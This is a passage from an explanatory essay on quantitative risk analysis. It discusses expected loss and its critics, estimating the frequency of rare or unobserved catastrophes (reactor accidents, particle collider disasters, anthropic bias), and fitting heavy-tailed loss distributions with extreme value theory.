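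The triplet for unlisted accidents also needs a figure for damage, and Kaplan and Garrick explain only how to estimate the frequency. Suppose that the listed scenarios have an expected loss of 0.2 deaths a year and that unlisted accidents happen once in 100,000 years. If an unlisted accident would kill 1,000 people, the extra row adds only 0.01 deaths a year. If it would kill a million, the row adds 10 deaths a year, fifty times as much as the listed scenarios. An accident-free record doesn't help to choose between these two death tolls. The row is still worth including, because without it the analyst would be assuming, without saying so, that unlisted accidents add nothing to the expected loss. But when losses have no clear upper bound, the total may depend mostly on a guess about the damage.

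### When the average never happens

Kaplan and Garrick thought an expected loss was incomplete. Beninson and Lindell went further in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* (1980), arguing that it has no useful meaning at very low probabilities. Their example, from a German reactor safety study, was an accident with a collective dose of 420 million man-rem. Collective dose is the sum of the radiation doses that everyone receives, so 42 million people receiving 10 rem each would make 420 million man-rem. The probability of this accident was 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per reactor-year, or 2 in 100 billion.

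If an accident has probability P and consequence Q, its expected consequence is P × Q. When P is small, the standard deviation is very close to Q × √P, so its ratio to the mean is about 1/√P. Beninson and Lindell's rounded figures follow. The last row represents 25 reactors running for 30 years.

| Reactor-years | Probability of the accident | Expected dose (man-rem) | Standard deviation (man-rem) | Standard deviation divided by mean |
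|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.008 | 1,900 | 220,000 |
| 25 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 750 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 | 50,000 | 8,000 |

The expected dose of 0.008 man-rem will never occur, because the actual dose will be either zero or 420 million man-rem. Beninson and Lindell concluded that the expectation is no use for comparisons, even if the probability is known exactly. They particularly disliked reports that compared an expected number of deaths with actual annual deaths from another cause.

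Beninson and Lindell were right that the average is useless as a forecast here. The reactors would have to run for 50 billion reactor-years before the standard deviation fell to the size of the mean. But the mean can still be correct, and useful for choosing between options, when the standard deviation is large. A second design that was identical except that the same accident was twice as likely would be worse, and its expected dose would be exactly twice as high. They partly conceded this, saying that the product of probability and consequence could still give some guidance for decisions.

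Their ratio also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the accidents. In the discussion after the paper, A. K. Burkart pointed out that the frequency they quoted was for one combination of release, weather, wind direction and site. Splitting an accident into a hundred equally likely variants makes each variant's ratio ten times as large, although the danger hasn't changed. The ratio is meaningful only for a plant's total risk. Burkart said that the German study would publish expected values summed over all the combinations, with a breakdown by type of release. Beninson approved of this, because a few types of release might account for most of the uncertainty.

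Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, argued in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (1992) that managers care much more about the particular case in front of them than about the average result of many similar cases. An average also puts catastrophes on the same scale as trivial events, which he thought led analysts to underestimate the catastrophes. In *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (2006), Haimes compares a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 with a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million. Both have an expected value of $100, but he says any investor can see that they are far from equal.

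The two risks are far from equal for most people, since losing $10 million would ruin them and losing $1,000 would not. For a company with billions of dollars and thousands of similar risks, they are nearly the same. The example therefore shows that a given sum matters more to some people than to others, which economists usually handle by averaging the usefulness of money instead of the money itself. It doesn't show that averaging is a fallacy, and it is hard to apply to deaths, because dying in a large accident is no worse for the victim than dying in a small one. Haimes's own, more modest remedy is to keep the ordinary average and report next to it a separate average for the rare, severe cases.

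Some analysts know Haimes's objection and use the expected value anyway. Aven discusses a 2007 paper by Willis that defines terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack does damage, times the expected damage if it does. Aven thinks Willis chose this definition because a single number makes it easy to compare targets and add up their risks. Aven accepts the average for road deaths. About 250 people had died on Norway's roads in the most recent year, and he was confident that the next year's figure would be close to that. He objects to using the average for terrorism because an expected loss of 0.01 deaths doesn't show whether an attack could kill millions.

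However, the expected loss does limit how likely very large losses can be. Since losses can't be negative, the chance of a loss of at least x is never more than the expected loss divided by x (Markov's inequality). If the expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year, the chance of an attack that kills a million people or more is at most one in 100 million a year. Someone who thinks such an attack is more likely than that should conclude that 0.01 is too low. For terrorism the figure could easily be wrong, and this seems to me a much better reason to distrust it than that it is an average.

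### Limit lines and extra weight for large accidents

Several proposals replace the average with a rule that is stricter about large accidents. The earliest was Farmer's 1967 limit line for radioactive releases, which engineers soon used in their calculations. Beattie (1975), for example, assumed that a reactor met Farmer's limit and calculated the highest resulting risk to any one member of the public, to help choose sites.

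In the simplest version of such a line, which Beninson and Lindell call a criterion curve, every point has the same product of probability and consequence. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. The line works for a plant that can have only one kind of accident. If a plant can have five kinds, each at half the permitted product, all five are below the line but the total expected loss is two and a half times the limit. Beninson and Lindell solve this by dividing the limit by the number of kinds of accident, or by adding up the products.

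They also complained that people confused this line with a limit on the exceedance curve. The two can look identical on a graph, but the line applies to each accident separately, while the limit applies to all accidents of at least a given size together. They thought Farmer's line might have come from this confusion, although in Wellock's account Farmer deliberately made it stricter for large accidents.

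A rule meant to prevent catastrophes can reject the safer of two plants. Suppose a regulator requires that accidents killing N or more people happen no more than 0.001/N times a year, which is an exceedance curve with a slope of −1. The first plant can have only one kind of accident, which would kill 100 people and happens once in 50,000 years. Its expected loss is 0.002 deaths a year, but it fails because the limit for 100 deaths is once in 100,000 years. The second plant stays just below the limit at every size up to a million deaths. It passes, although its expected loss is about 0.014 deaths a year, seven times as high, and it could have far worse accidents.

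The second plant's expected loss also depends on the size of the largest possible accident. Each tenfold increase in that size adds 0.0023 deaths a year, so without a maximum the limit would permit an infinite expected loss. The regulator could avoid this with a steeper line, such as one with a slope of −2 that permits 0.001/N² accidents a year that kill N or more people. A plant just below that line would have an expected loss of about 0.0016 deaths a year, however large the accidents can be. But this rule permits accidents that kill 1,000 or more people only once in a billion years, and no one could confirm from operating records that a plant complies.

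Aven doubts that fixed risk limits improve safety, because a government choosing between a limit of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 will tend to choose the weaker one to keep its options open. Most projects then pass easily, and analysts spend their time proving that they do. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the idea of an acceptable level of risk. They argued that a sensible person takes a risk only in return for some benefit, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap measure would remove it. They would rather show people the risk curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth the extra money.

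Another fix gives large accidents extra weight by raising the consequence, Q, to a power γ greater than 1, so that P × Q becomes P × Q^γ. Beninson and Lindell reported that most authors favoured something like this at very low probabilities. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either an accident that kills 10 people every year or one that kills 1,000 people once in 500 years.

| Power γ | Yearly accident, 10 deaths | Accident every 500 years, 1,000 deaths | Measure with the higher score |
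|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Prevent the yearly accident |
| 1.5 | 32 | 63 | Prevent the rare accident |
| 2 | 100 | 2,000 | Prevent the rare accident |

When γ rises above about 1.35, the government switches to preventing the rare accident, which saves two lives a year on average instead of ten. Over 50 years, preventing the yearly accident would save about 500 people. There is a 90 per cent chance that the rare accident would not happen in that time, in which case preventing it would save nobody.

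Weighting also makes the problem of unbounded losses worse. A heavy-tailed hazard with a tail exponent of 1.5 has a finite expected loss, but with γ = 2 the weighted total depends on the mean square of the loss, which is infinite unless the loss has a maximum. An analyst who adopted the weighting because the largest losses were so uncertain would get a result that depended on them even more.

### Why count every death equally

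The simplest defence of expected loss is that it gives every death the same weight. Suppose 10 million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some hazard in a year. The expected number of deaths is 10, whether the victims would die one at a time or all together. Each person's risk is the same in both cases. A government that gives large accidents more weight will spend more to protect someone from a shared disaster than to protect her neighbour from an equally likely death alone, and it needs a reason to do so.

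Expected losses can also simply be added across hazards, even if the hazards are connected. If there are many independent hazards, the actual total will usually be close to that sum. For instance, 10,000 independent hazards that each have a 1 per cent chance of killing 10 people in a year have an expected total of 1,000 deaths. The standard deviation of that total is only about a tenth of the mean, while for each hazard alone it is about ten times the mean. Beninson and Lindell's objection therefore has little force for a government that manages thousands of moderately rare risks. It still matters for a single catastrophe that outweighs all the rest, or for hazards with a common cause. The losses won't average out in those cases, so the defence has to rely on the equal value of each life.

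A single expected-loss figure also lets a government compare very different safety measures. In one of Aven's examples, a measure costs €2 million and reduces the expected number of deaths by 0.1, which comes to €20 million per life saved. If the same money would save more people elsewhere, spending it on this measure leads to more deaths overall. Aven is wary of such calculations because they largely ignore uncertainty.

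People may have good reasons to fear one large accident more than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) examined the common view that the large accident is worse for society. Drawing on several empirical studies, they concluded that no formula based only on the number of deaths was sufficiently justified. Part of their explanation was that people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. The release at Three Mile Island was small, so any formula based on deaths would score the accident near zero, yet it exposed weaknesses in the design and operation of reactors.

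Their conclusion counts against both raising deaths to a power and using plain expected deaths to measure an accident's whole effect on society. A large accident may overwhelm hospitals, destroy a town's economy or lead a country to close safe plants along with dangerous ones. An analyst can estimate each of these effects and include it as a separate consequence. An exponent hides them and applies the same correction to a plane crash as to a reactor accident, although the two may affect society very differently.

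Beninson and Lindell offered another reason for treating catastrophes differently. A society might refuse to accept a new kind of disaster at any probability, but tolerate one more source of a disaster it already faces. Refusing at any probability is too strict, since it would rule out an activity that saved thousands of lives a year because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of a new kind of disaster. It is more reasonable to require better evidence from someone introducing a risk of a new kind of catastrophe than from someone adding slightly to the risk of a familiar one, because nobody has yet had the chance to learn how the new kind happens or how bad it can get.

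Even people who accept expected loss as the right basis for choosing between safety measures need the curve for other purposes. Beninson and Lindell note that where accidents are common, the authorities can use the average to decide how many hospital beds to provide. But an average of 10 casualties a year could mean 10 every year, or 10,000 on one day in a thousand years. A health service that planned for the average would be almost useless on that day.

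## Estimating the frequency of events that have rarely or never happened

When a hazard strikes often, an analyst can estimate its frequency by dividing the number of events by the years of observation. If it has never struck, the same division gives zero, which is not a credible estimate for meltdowns or dam failures. The analyst then has to infer what they can from the years without an event, or turn to near misses, expert opinion or theoretical arguments. The record is also harder to interpret for the very worst events, because anyone reading it must have survived.

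### Zero events in n years

Suppose an event has a small unknown chance p of happening in any year, independently of other years. The probability of n years without one, roughly e^(−pn), falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so

95 per cent upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out that it occurs in 3 per cent of operations.

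Rasmussen's team had data from 200 reactor-years, with no meltdowns. That record gives an upper bound of one in 67 per reactor-year, which is 300 times the team's estimate of one in 20,000. Lowering the bound to one in 20,000 from the operating record alone would have required 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

The bound means that if p were higher than 3/n, the chance of a record with no events would be less than 5 per cent. It doesn't mean that p is 95 per cent likely to be lower than 3/n, and it is not a best estimate. Multiplying 3/n by the size of the loss gives an upper bound on the expected loss, which may be far above the true figure.

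Bayesian analysts can estimate the frequency itself, but they must first choose a prior, a distribution of belief about the frequency before seeing the record. The table shows what 200 reactor-years without an event imply under five priors.

| Prior belief about the frequency per reactor-year | Mean estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| All frequencies equally likely | 1 in 200 |
| Density proportional to 1/√frequency (the Jeffreys prior) | 1 in 400 |
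| All powers of ten equally likely, from 10⁻⁸ to 1 | 1 in 2,500 |
| All powers of ten equally likely, from 10⁻¹² to 1 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,200 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 100 although the data are the same. More data would narrow the gap. After 2,000 reactor-years without an event, the first prior would give one in 2,000 and the last would give one in 22,000, a factor of 11. But for an event that might happen once in a million years, the choice of prior would still matter after any period we could realistically observe.

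### Near misses and expert judgement

An accident precursor is an event that would have become an accident if a few more things had gone wrong. In September 1977, for example, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve in time, so a count of meltdowns would not include the event. Eighteen months later, similar failures melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

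For each precursor, analysts use fault trees and event trees to calculate the probability that it would have led to a meltdown, given what had already failed. They add up these probabilities and divide the total by the number of reactor-years. Suppose 500 reactor-years produced 20 precursors that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a meltdown and one that had a one-in-20 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, and dividing by 500 gives about one meltdown in 7,000 reactor-years.

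The method gets much more information from a short record than counting meltdowns does, but it still depends on the models. If the analysts had given the worst precursor a one-in-200 chance, the estimate would have been one in 20,000. The method also leaves out any near miss that nobody reported or recognised as one.

When there are too few precursors, analysts can ask experts. In structured expert judgement, the organiser questions each expert separately and asks for a range as well as a best guess. In the best-known method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows. If an expert gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 quantities, about two of the true values should fall outside them. An expert who misses ten is overconfident and gets little weight in the combined estimate. Weighting experts by their test results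 is better than trusting the most senior one. However, the test questions have to be about things that people have measured, and someone who is good at estimating how often pumps fail may be bad at estimating the frequency of one-in-a-million events.

The organiser must also decide how to combine the answers. Experts put the frequency of the shutdown failure at between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The ordinary average of those two figures is about one in 200, and the geometric average (the square root of their product) is one in 1,000. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the correct expected frequency, but it also lets the most pessimistic expert largely determine the result.

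### The reactor record after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Enough reactor accidents have now happened to test the early predictions roughly. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The count is three if Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) are one event each, and five if the three reactors that melted down after the tsunami at Fukushima are counted separately. The observed frequency is therefore between one per 5,000 and one per 2,000 reactor-years.

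At Rasmussen's figure of one in 20,000, the expected number of accidents worldwide in that time was only 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of three or more was between 1 and 4 per cent. This test assumes independent events, so three is the right number to use. His team stated an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, which puts the observed rate close to the top of their range.

Rasmussen's team, however, was estimating the risk from American reactors. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that was unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building. The United States has had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. If the risk were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 18 per cent, so the American record doesn't contradict the estimate. But the usual count excludes accidents at research and prototype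 reactors, such as the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

Which past accidents to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. Chernobyl is weak evidence about the pumps of a plant in Ohio, but a government estimating how often a reactor somewhere will melt down has to include it. The government also has to include Fukushima, even though few other plants face such large tsunamis. Excluding an accident is convincing only if the analyst would have made the same exclusion before it happened. Every accident has unusual features, so an analyst who excludes each one for that reason will always count zero.

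The predicted frequency of core damage at a single nuclear plant is almost impossible to check. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that no reactor still in operation has ever suffered core damage, so the figure for each reactor comes from a model. If a plant's predicted frequency is one in 100,000 per year, it has a 99.94 per cent chance of running for 60 years without core damage. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the chance is still 99.4 per cent.

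*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analyses 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, classed by their cost, which avoids having to define core damage. Accidents costing more than $20 million had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, but the model still gave a 50 per cent chance of a loss at least as large as Three Mile Island's within 10 years, Chernobyl's within 27 and Fukushima's within 50. With about 400 reactors running, that means a loss the size of Three Mile Island's or larger roughly once every 6,000 reactor-years, and one the size of Fukushima's or larger roughly once every 29,000.

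### When the argument itself may be wrong

For events that have never happened, the lowest estimates usually come from theory, and theorists make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

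P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument looks solid, with only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in 1,000. The result is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would barely change, but if they halved the chance of a flaw, the total would halve.

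A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The error can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

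One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This holds for moderate probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. They also consider that their own paper could be wrong. Even if the chance of that is 90 per cent, the estimate in their example rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

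The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't weaken the bridge, so the sensible value is the probability a well-informed person would have assigned without seeing the argument. If someone miscalculates an asteroid's orbit, the general frequency of impacts provides a starting point. A new kind of experiment has no such base rate, so a sceptic can make the correction almost disappear by choosing one in a billion instead of one in 1,000.

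The chance of a flaw is easier to reduce. Other scientists can repeat the calculation or reach the same conclusion from a different theory, which helps most if the two arguments don't share assumptions. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, had earlier asked for such a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, part of the dispute over particle colliders.

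### The collider dispute

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Shortly before it started up, some people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek said this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that such collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the Earth, whereas a positively charged one would collect electrons and remain harmless.

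Brookhaven appointed a panel that included Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. Its report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that a disaster required four things: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it had to last long enough, the lumps had to be negatively charged, and the collisions had to be able to make them. The panel thought each of these unlikely and considered the theoretical case for safety sufficient.

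It also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, including about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that this evidence may not apply to colliders. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet produced would fly off at enormous speed and probably break up in its next collision, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave a strangelet almost motionless.

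Dar and colleagues at CERN therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet had to be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of making one there was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

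Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that this was wrong. At a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, 500 million years of operation would produce one catastrophe on average and have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound on the probability of catastrophe was 2 × 10⁻⁸, which amounts to up to 120 expected deaths in a world population of 6 billion.

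| Bound on the chance of catastrophe in ten years | Source | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Dar and colleagues, main bound | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 12,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 |

Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk with the same expected number of deaths was at least as bad. British policy on radioactive waste capped the risk to small groups of people at about one in a million a year. He calculated that scaling this limit up to the whole population would require a catastrophe risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if one counted future generations.

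The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the panel removed such remarks, refined its calculations and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. According to Kent, the government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the original version, and Brookhaven did not seek approval again.

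De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A better objection is that the bound is a ceiling, not an estimate, so the 120 deaths are not a prediction. Kent said this himself and added that the evidence was consistent with zero risk. He asked only whether the bounds were reassuring on their own, and he was right that they were not. They could even be somewhat too low. In a note added in 2015, he observed that if the risk were as high as the panel's figures allow, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. By the rule of three, bounds with 95 per cent confidence would have to be three times as high.

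This left the theoretical argument. If each of the panel's four conditions had an independent 1 per cent chance of being true, the probability of all four being true would be 10⁻⁸, which implies 60 expected deaths. The panel thought some of the conditions were much less likely than 1 per cent, but all four assessments relied on the same theory of quarks, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

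Others told Kent that he was ignoring the benefits of the research. He accepted that benefits might justify a risk, but not that they could make it negligible. Some physicists proposed that a new risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. He answered that a natural risk doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

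*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that CERN might have benefited from a delay at its rival RHIC, which suggests that CERN's physicists had no reason to favour RHIC. But CERN was planning a similar experiment, ALICE, at higher energy. Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller for ALICE than for RHIC, which would put the bound on the risk near one in 10,000 a year. They advised looking for better limits.

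The dispute resumed over CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this time mostly about black holes. Most physicists expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe, which Ord and colleagues praised. Several theories imply that the black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

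Ord and colleagues still thought more work was necessary. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument that it was that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The probability could be that low if the theory is right, but nobody can be that sure of a theory. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) considered a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They cautiously assumed that black holes never evaporate, and again used the survival of dense stars to set an upper limit on the danger.

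The LHC has been colliding particles for about 15 years without a disaster. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the frequency of disaster is below one in five per year. Even this bound is questionable, because a disaster would have left nobody to do the calculation.

### What survivors can infer from their own survival

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 survive theirs. Geologists on the 550 surviving planets would find evidence of an eruption on only one planet in 11, which understates the true chance of one in two by a factor of 5.5. If life never survived an eruption, the surviving planets would have no eruptions in their records, however common eruptions were.

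This example follows *Anthropic Shadow*, in which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but says that it leaves out half of the evidence. If eruptions were that common, life would probably have died out, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. The two effects cancel, which makes the observed frequency a fair estimate.

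The dispute is about whether geologists should count their own survival as evidence of how often eruptions happen. Suppose they find two eruptions in 22 periods. If they take their survival for granted, this record is about 15 times as likely when the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in two as when it is one in 11. If they also count their survival as evidence, the record is about 5,000 times as likely when the chance is one in 11.

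Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen life there end, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence about how often such catastrophes happen, and a human who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion. This argument is persuasive when applied to one particular planet. Someone who thinks the universe contains countless planets may answer that some will have survivors whatever the frequency, so finding oneself among them is no surprise. Thomas acknowledges that how to reason about one's own existence is controversial.

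Some records do not depend on human survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noted that the other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years. This record can't be used to estimate the risk of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill any observer at the moment she saw it. For that risk, they used the Earth's age. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such events happen less often than about once in a billion years. Since they took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to trigger a catastrophe, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a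 year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that a planet's formation date is no evidence about dangers that can strike only after it has formed, such as asteroids. The inference works only for catastrophes that would also stop planets from forming, such as vacuum decay. He added that under the panel's more cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

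If survival counts as evidence, applying the 3/n rule to the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed gives an upper bound of about one in 67,000 a year on the risk of natural extinction. This bound doesn't cover dangers that people have created, because the years before a technology existed provide no evidence about its risk. For a technology that is 50 years old, the same rule gives an upper bound of 6 per cent a year.

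## Estimating the size of losses from a heavy-tailed record

To turn a frequency into an expected loss, an analyst also needs the mean size of a loss. When the tail is heavy, the average of the losses on record is usually lower than the true mean, because much of that mean comes from losses so rare that the record probably contains none of them. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the larger losses on record to estimate how often even larger ones happen. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes. Statisticians have since applied it to nuclear accidents, wars and epidemics, and have mostly found tail exponents below 1, which imply an infinite mean.

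### Why the average of past losses misleads

Take a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of 1 and a tail exponent α of 1.1. Its mean is 1.1 / 0.1 = 11. The part of the mean that comes from losses above x is

α/(α − 1) × x^(1−α) = 11 × x^(−0.1)

For x = 1,000 this is 5.5, or half the mean. The chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 is 1,000^(−1.1), about 1 in 2,000, so a record of 100 events has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. Across records without such a loss, the sample mean averages 5.5, half the true mean. In a record that contains one, that loss alone adds at least 10 to the sample mean, and typically far more. The sample mean is correct on average over all possible records, but an analyst has only one record, which will probably give too low a figure.

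The estimate improves very slowly as the record grows. A record needs about 1,400 events to have an even chance of including a loss above 1,000. A quarter of the mean comes from losses above 1 million, which happen about once in 4 million events.

When α is 1 or less, the average never settles, and the table shows why. In half of all records of n events, the largest loss exceeds roughly (n / ln 2)^(1/α). Dividing that loss by n gives the amount it adds to the average.

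| Events in the record | Median largest loss, α = 2 | Added to the average | Median largest loss, α = 0.7 | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.12 | 1,220 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 32,600 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 120 | 0.01 | 874,000 | 87 |

With α = 2, the largest loss affects the average less and less as the record grows, and the average settles at 2. With α = 0.7, the largest loss's contribution to the average grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the record becomes ten times as long. The average rises unevenly. It can drift down for a long time and then jump when a loss exceeds all earlier ones, so a calm period may look like an improvement.

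### Fitting the tail

The analyst first chooses a threshold u and keeps only the losses above it. As Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, explain, a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies this. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

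P(X − u > w | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here w is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the losses have a maximum. The distribution describes only the tail, so small losses can follow a different pattern. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude those small losses but low enough to leave enough large ones to fit.

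The next step is to find the values of ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. A computer has to search for them. If the tail is exactly Pareto above u, however, there is a simple formula, the Hill estimator. For k losses x₁ to x_k above the threshold,

estimate of α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is about α/√k. For the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k.

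Suppose u is 10 and the losses above it are 12, 15, 25, 60 and 900. The logarithms of their ratios to u add up to 7.80, so the estimate of α is 5 / 7.80 = 0.64, with a standard error of 0.29. If the largest loss had been 9,000 instead of 900, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.50, while the average of the five losses would have risen from 202 to 1,822. Taking logarithms limits the effect of any one loss, so α can be estimated even from a record that is useless for estimating the mean.

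The analyst then checks whether the estimate is stable. If losses above u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do losses above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst can therefore repeat the fit at many thresholds and look for a range over which ξ stays roughly constant. If α keeps rising with the threshold, the tail is probably thinner than a power law.

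Two other common checks are graphs. The first plots the mean excess, which is the average amount by which losses above a threshold exceed it, against the threshold. The plot is flat for an exponential tail and rises in a straight line for a heavy tail with a finite mean. The second plots the largest loss so far as a share of total losses so far. If the mean is finite, this share falls towards zero as the record grows.

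Finally, the analyst extrapolates. If losses above u happen λ times a year, losses above some larger x happen about

λ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

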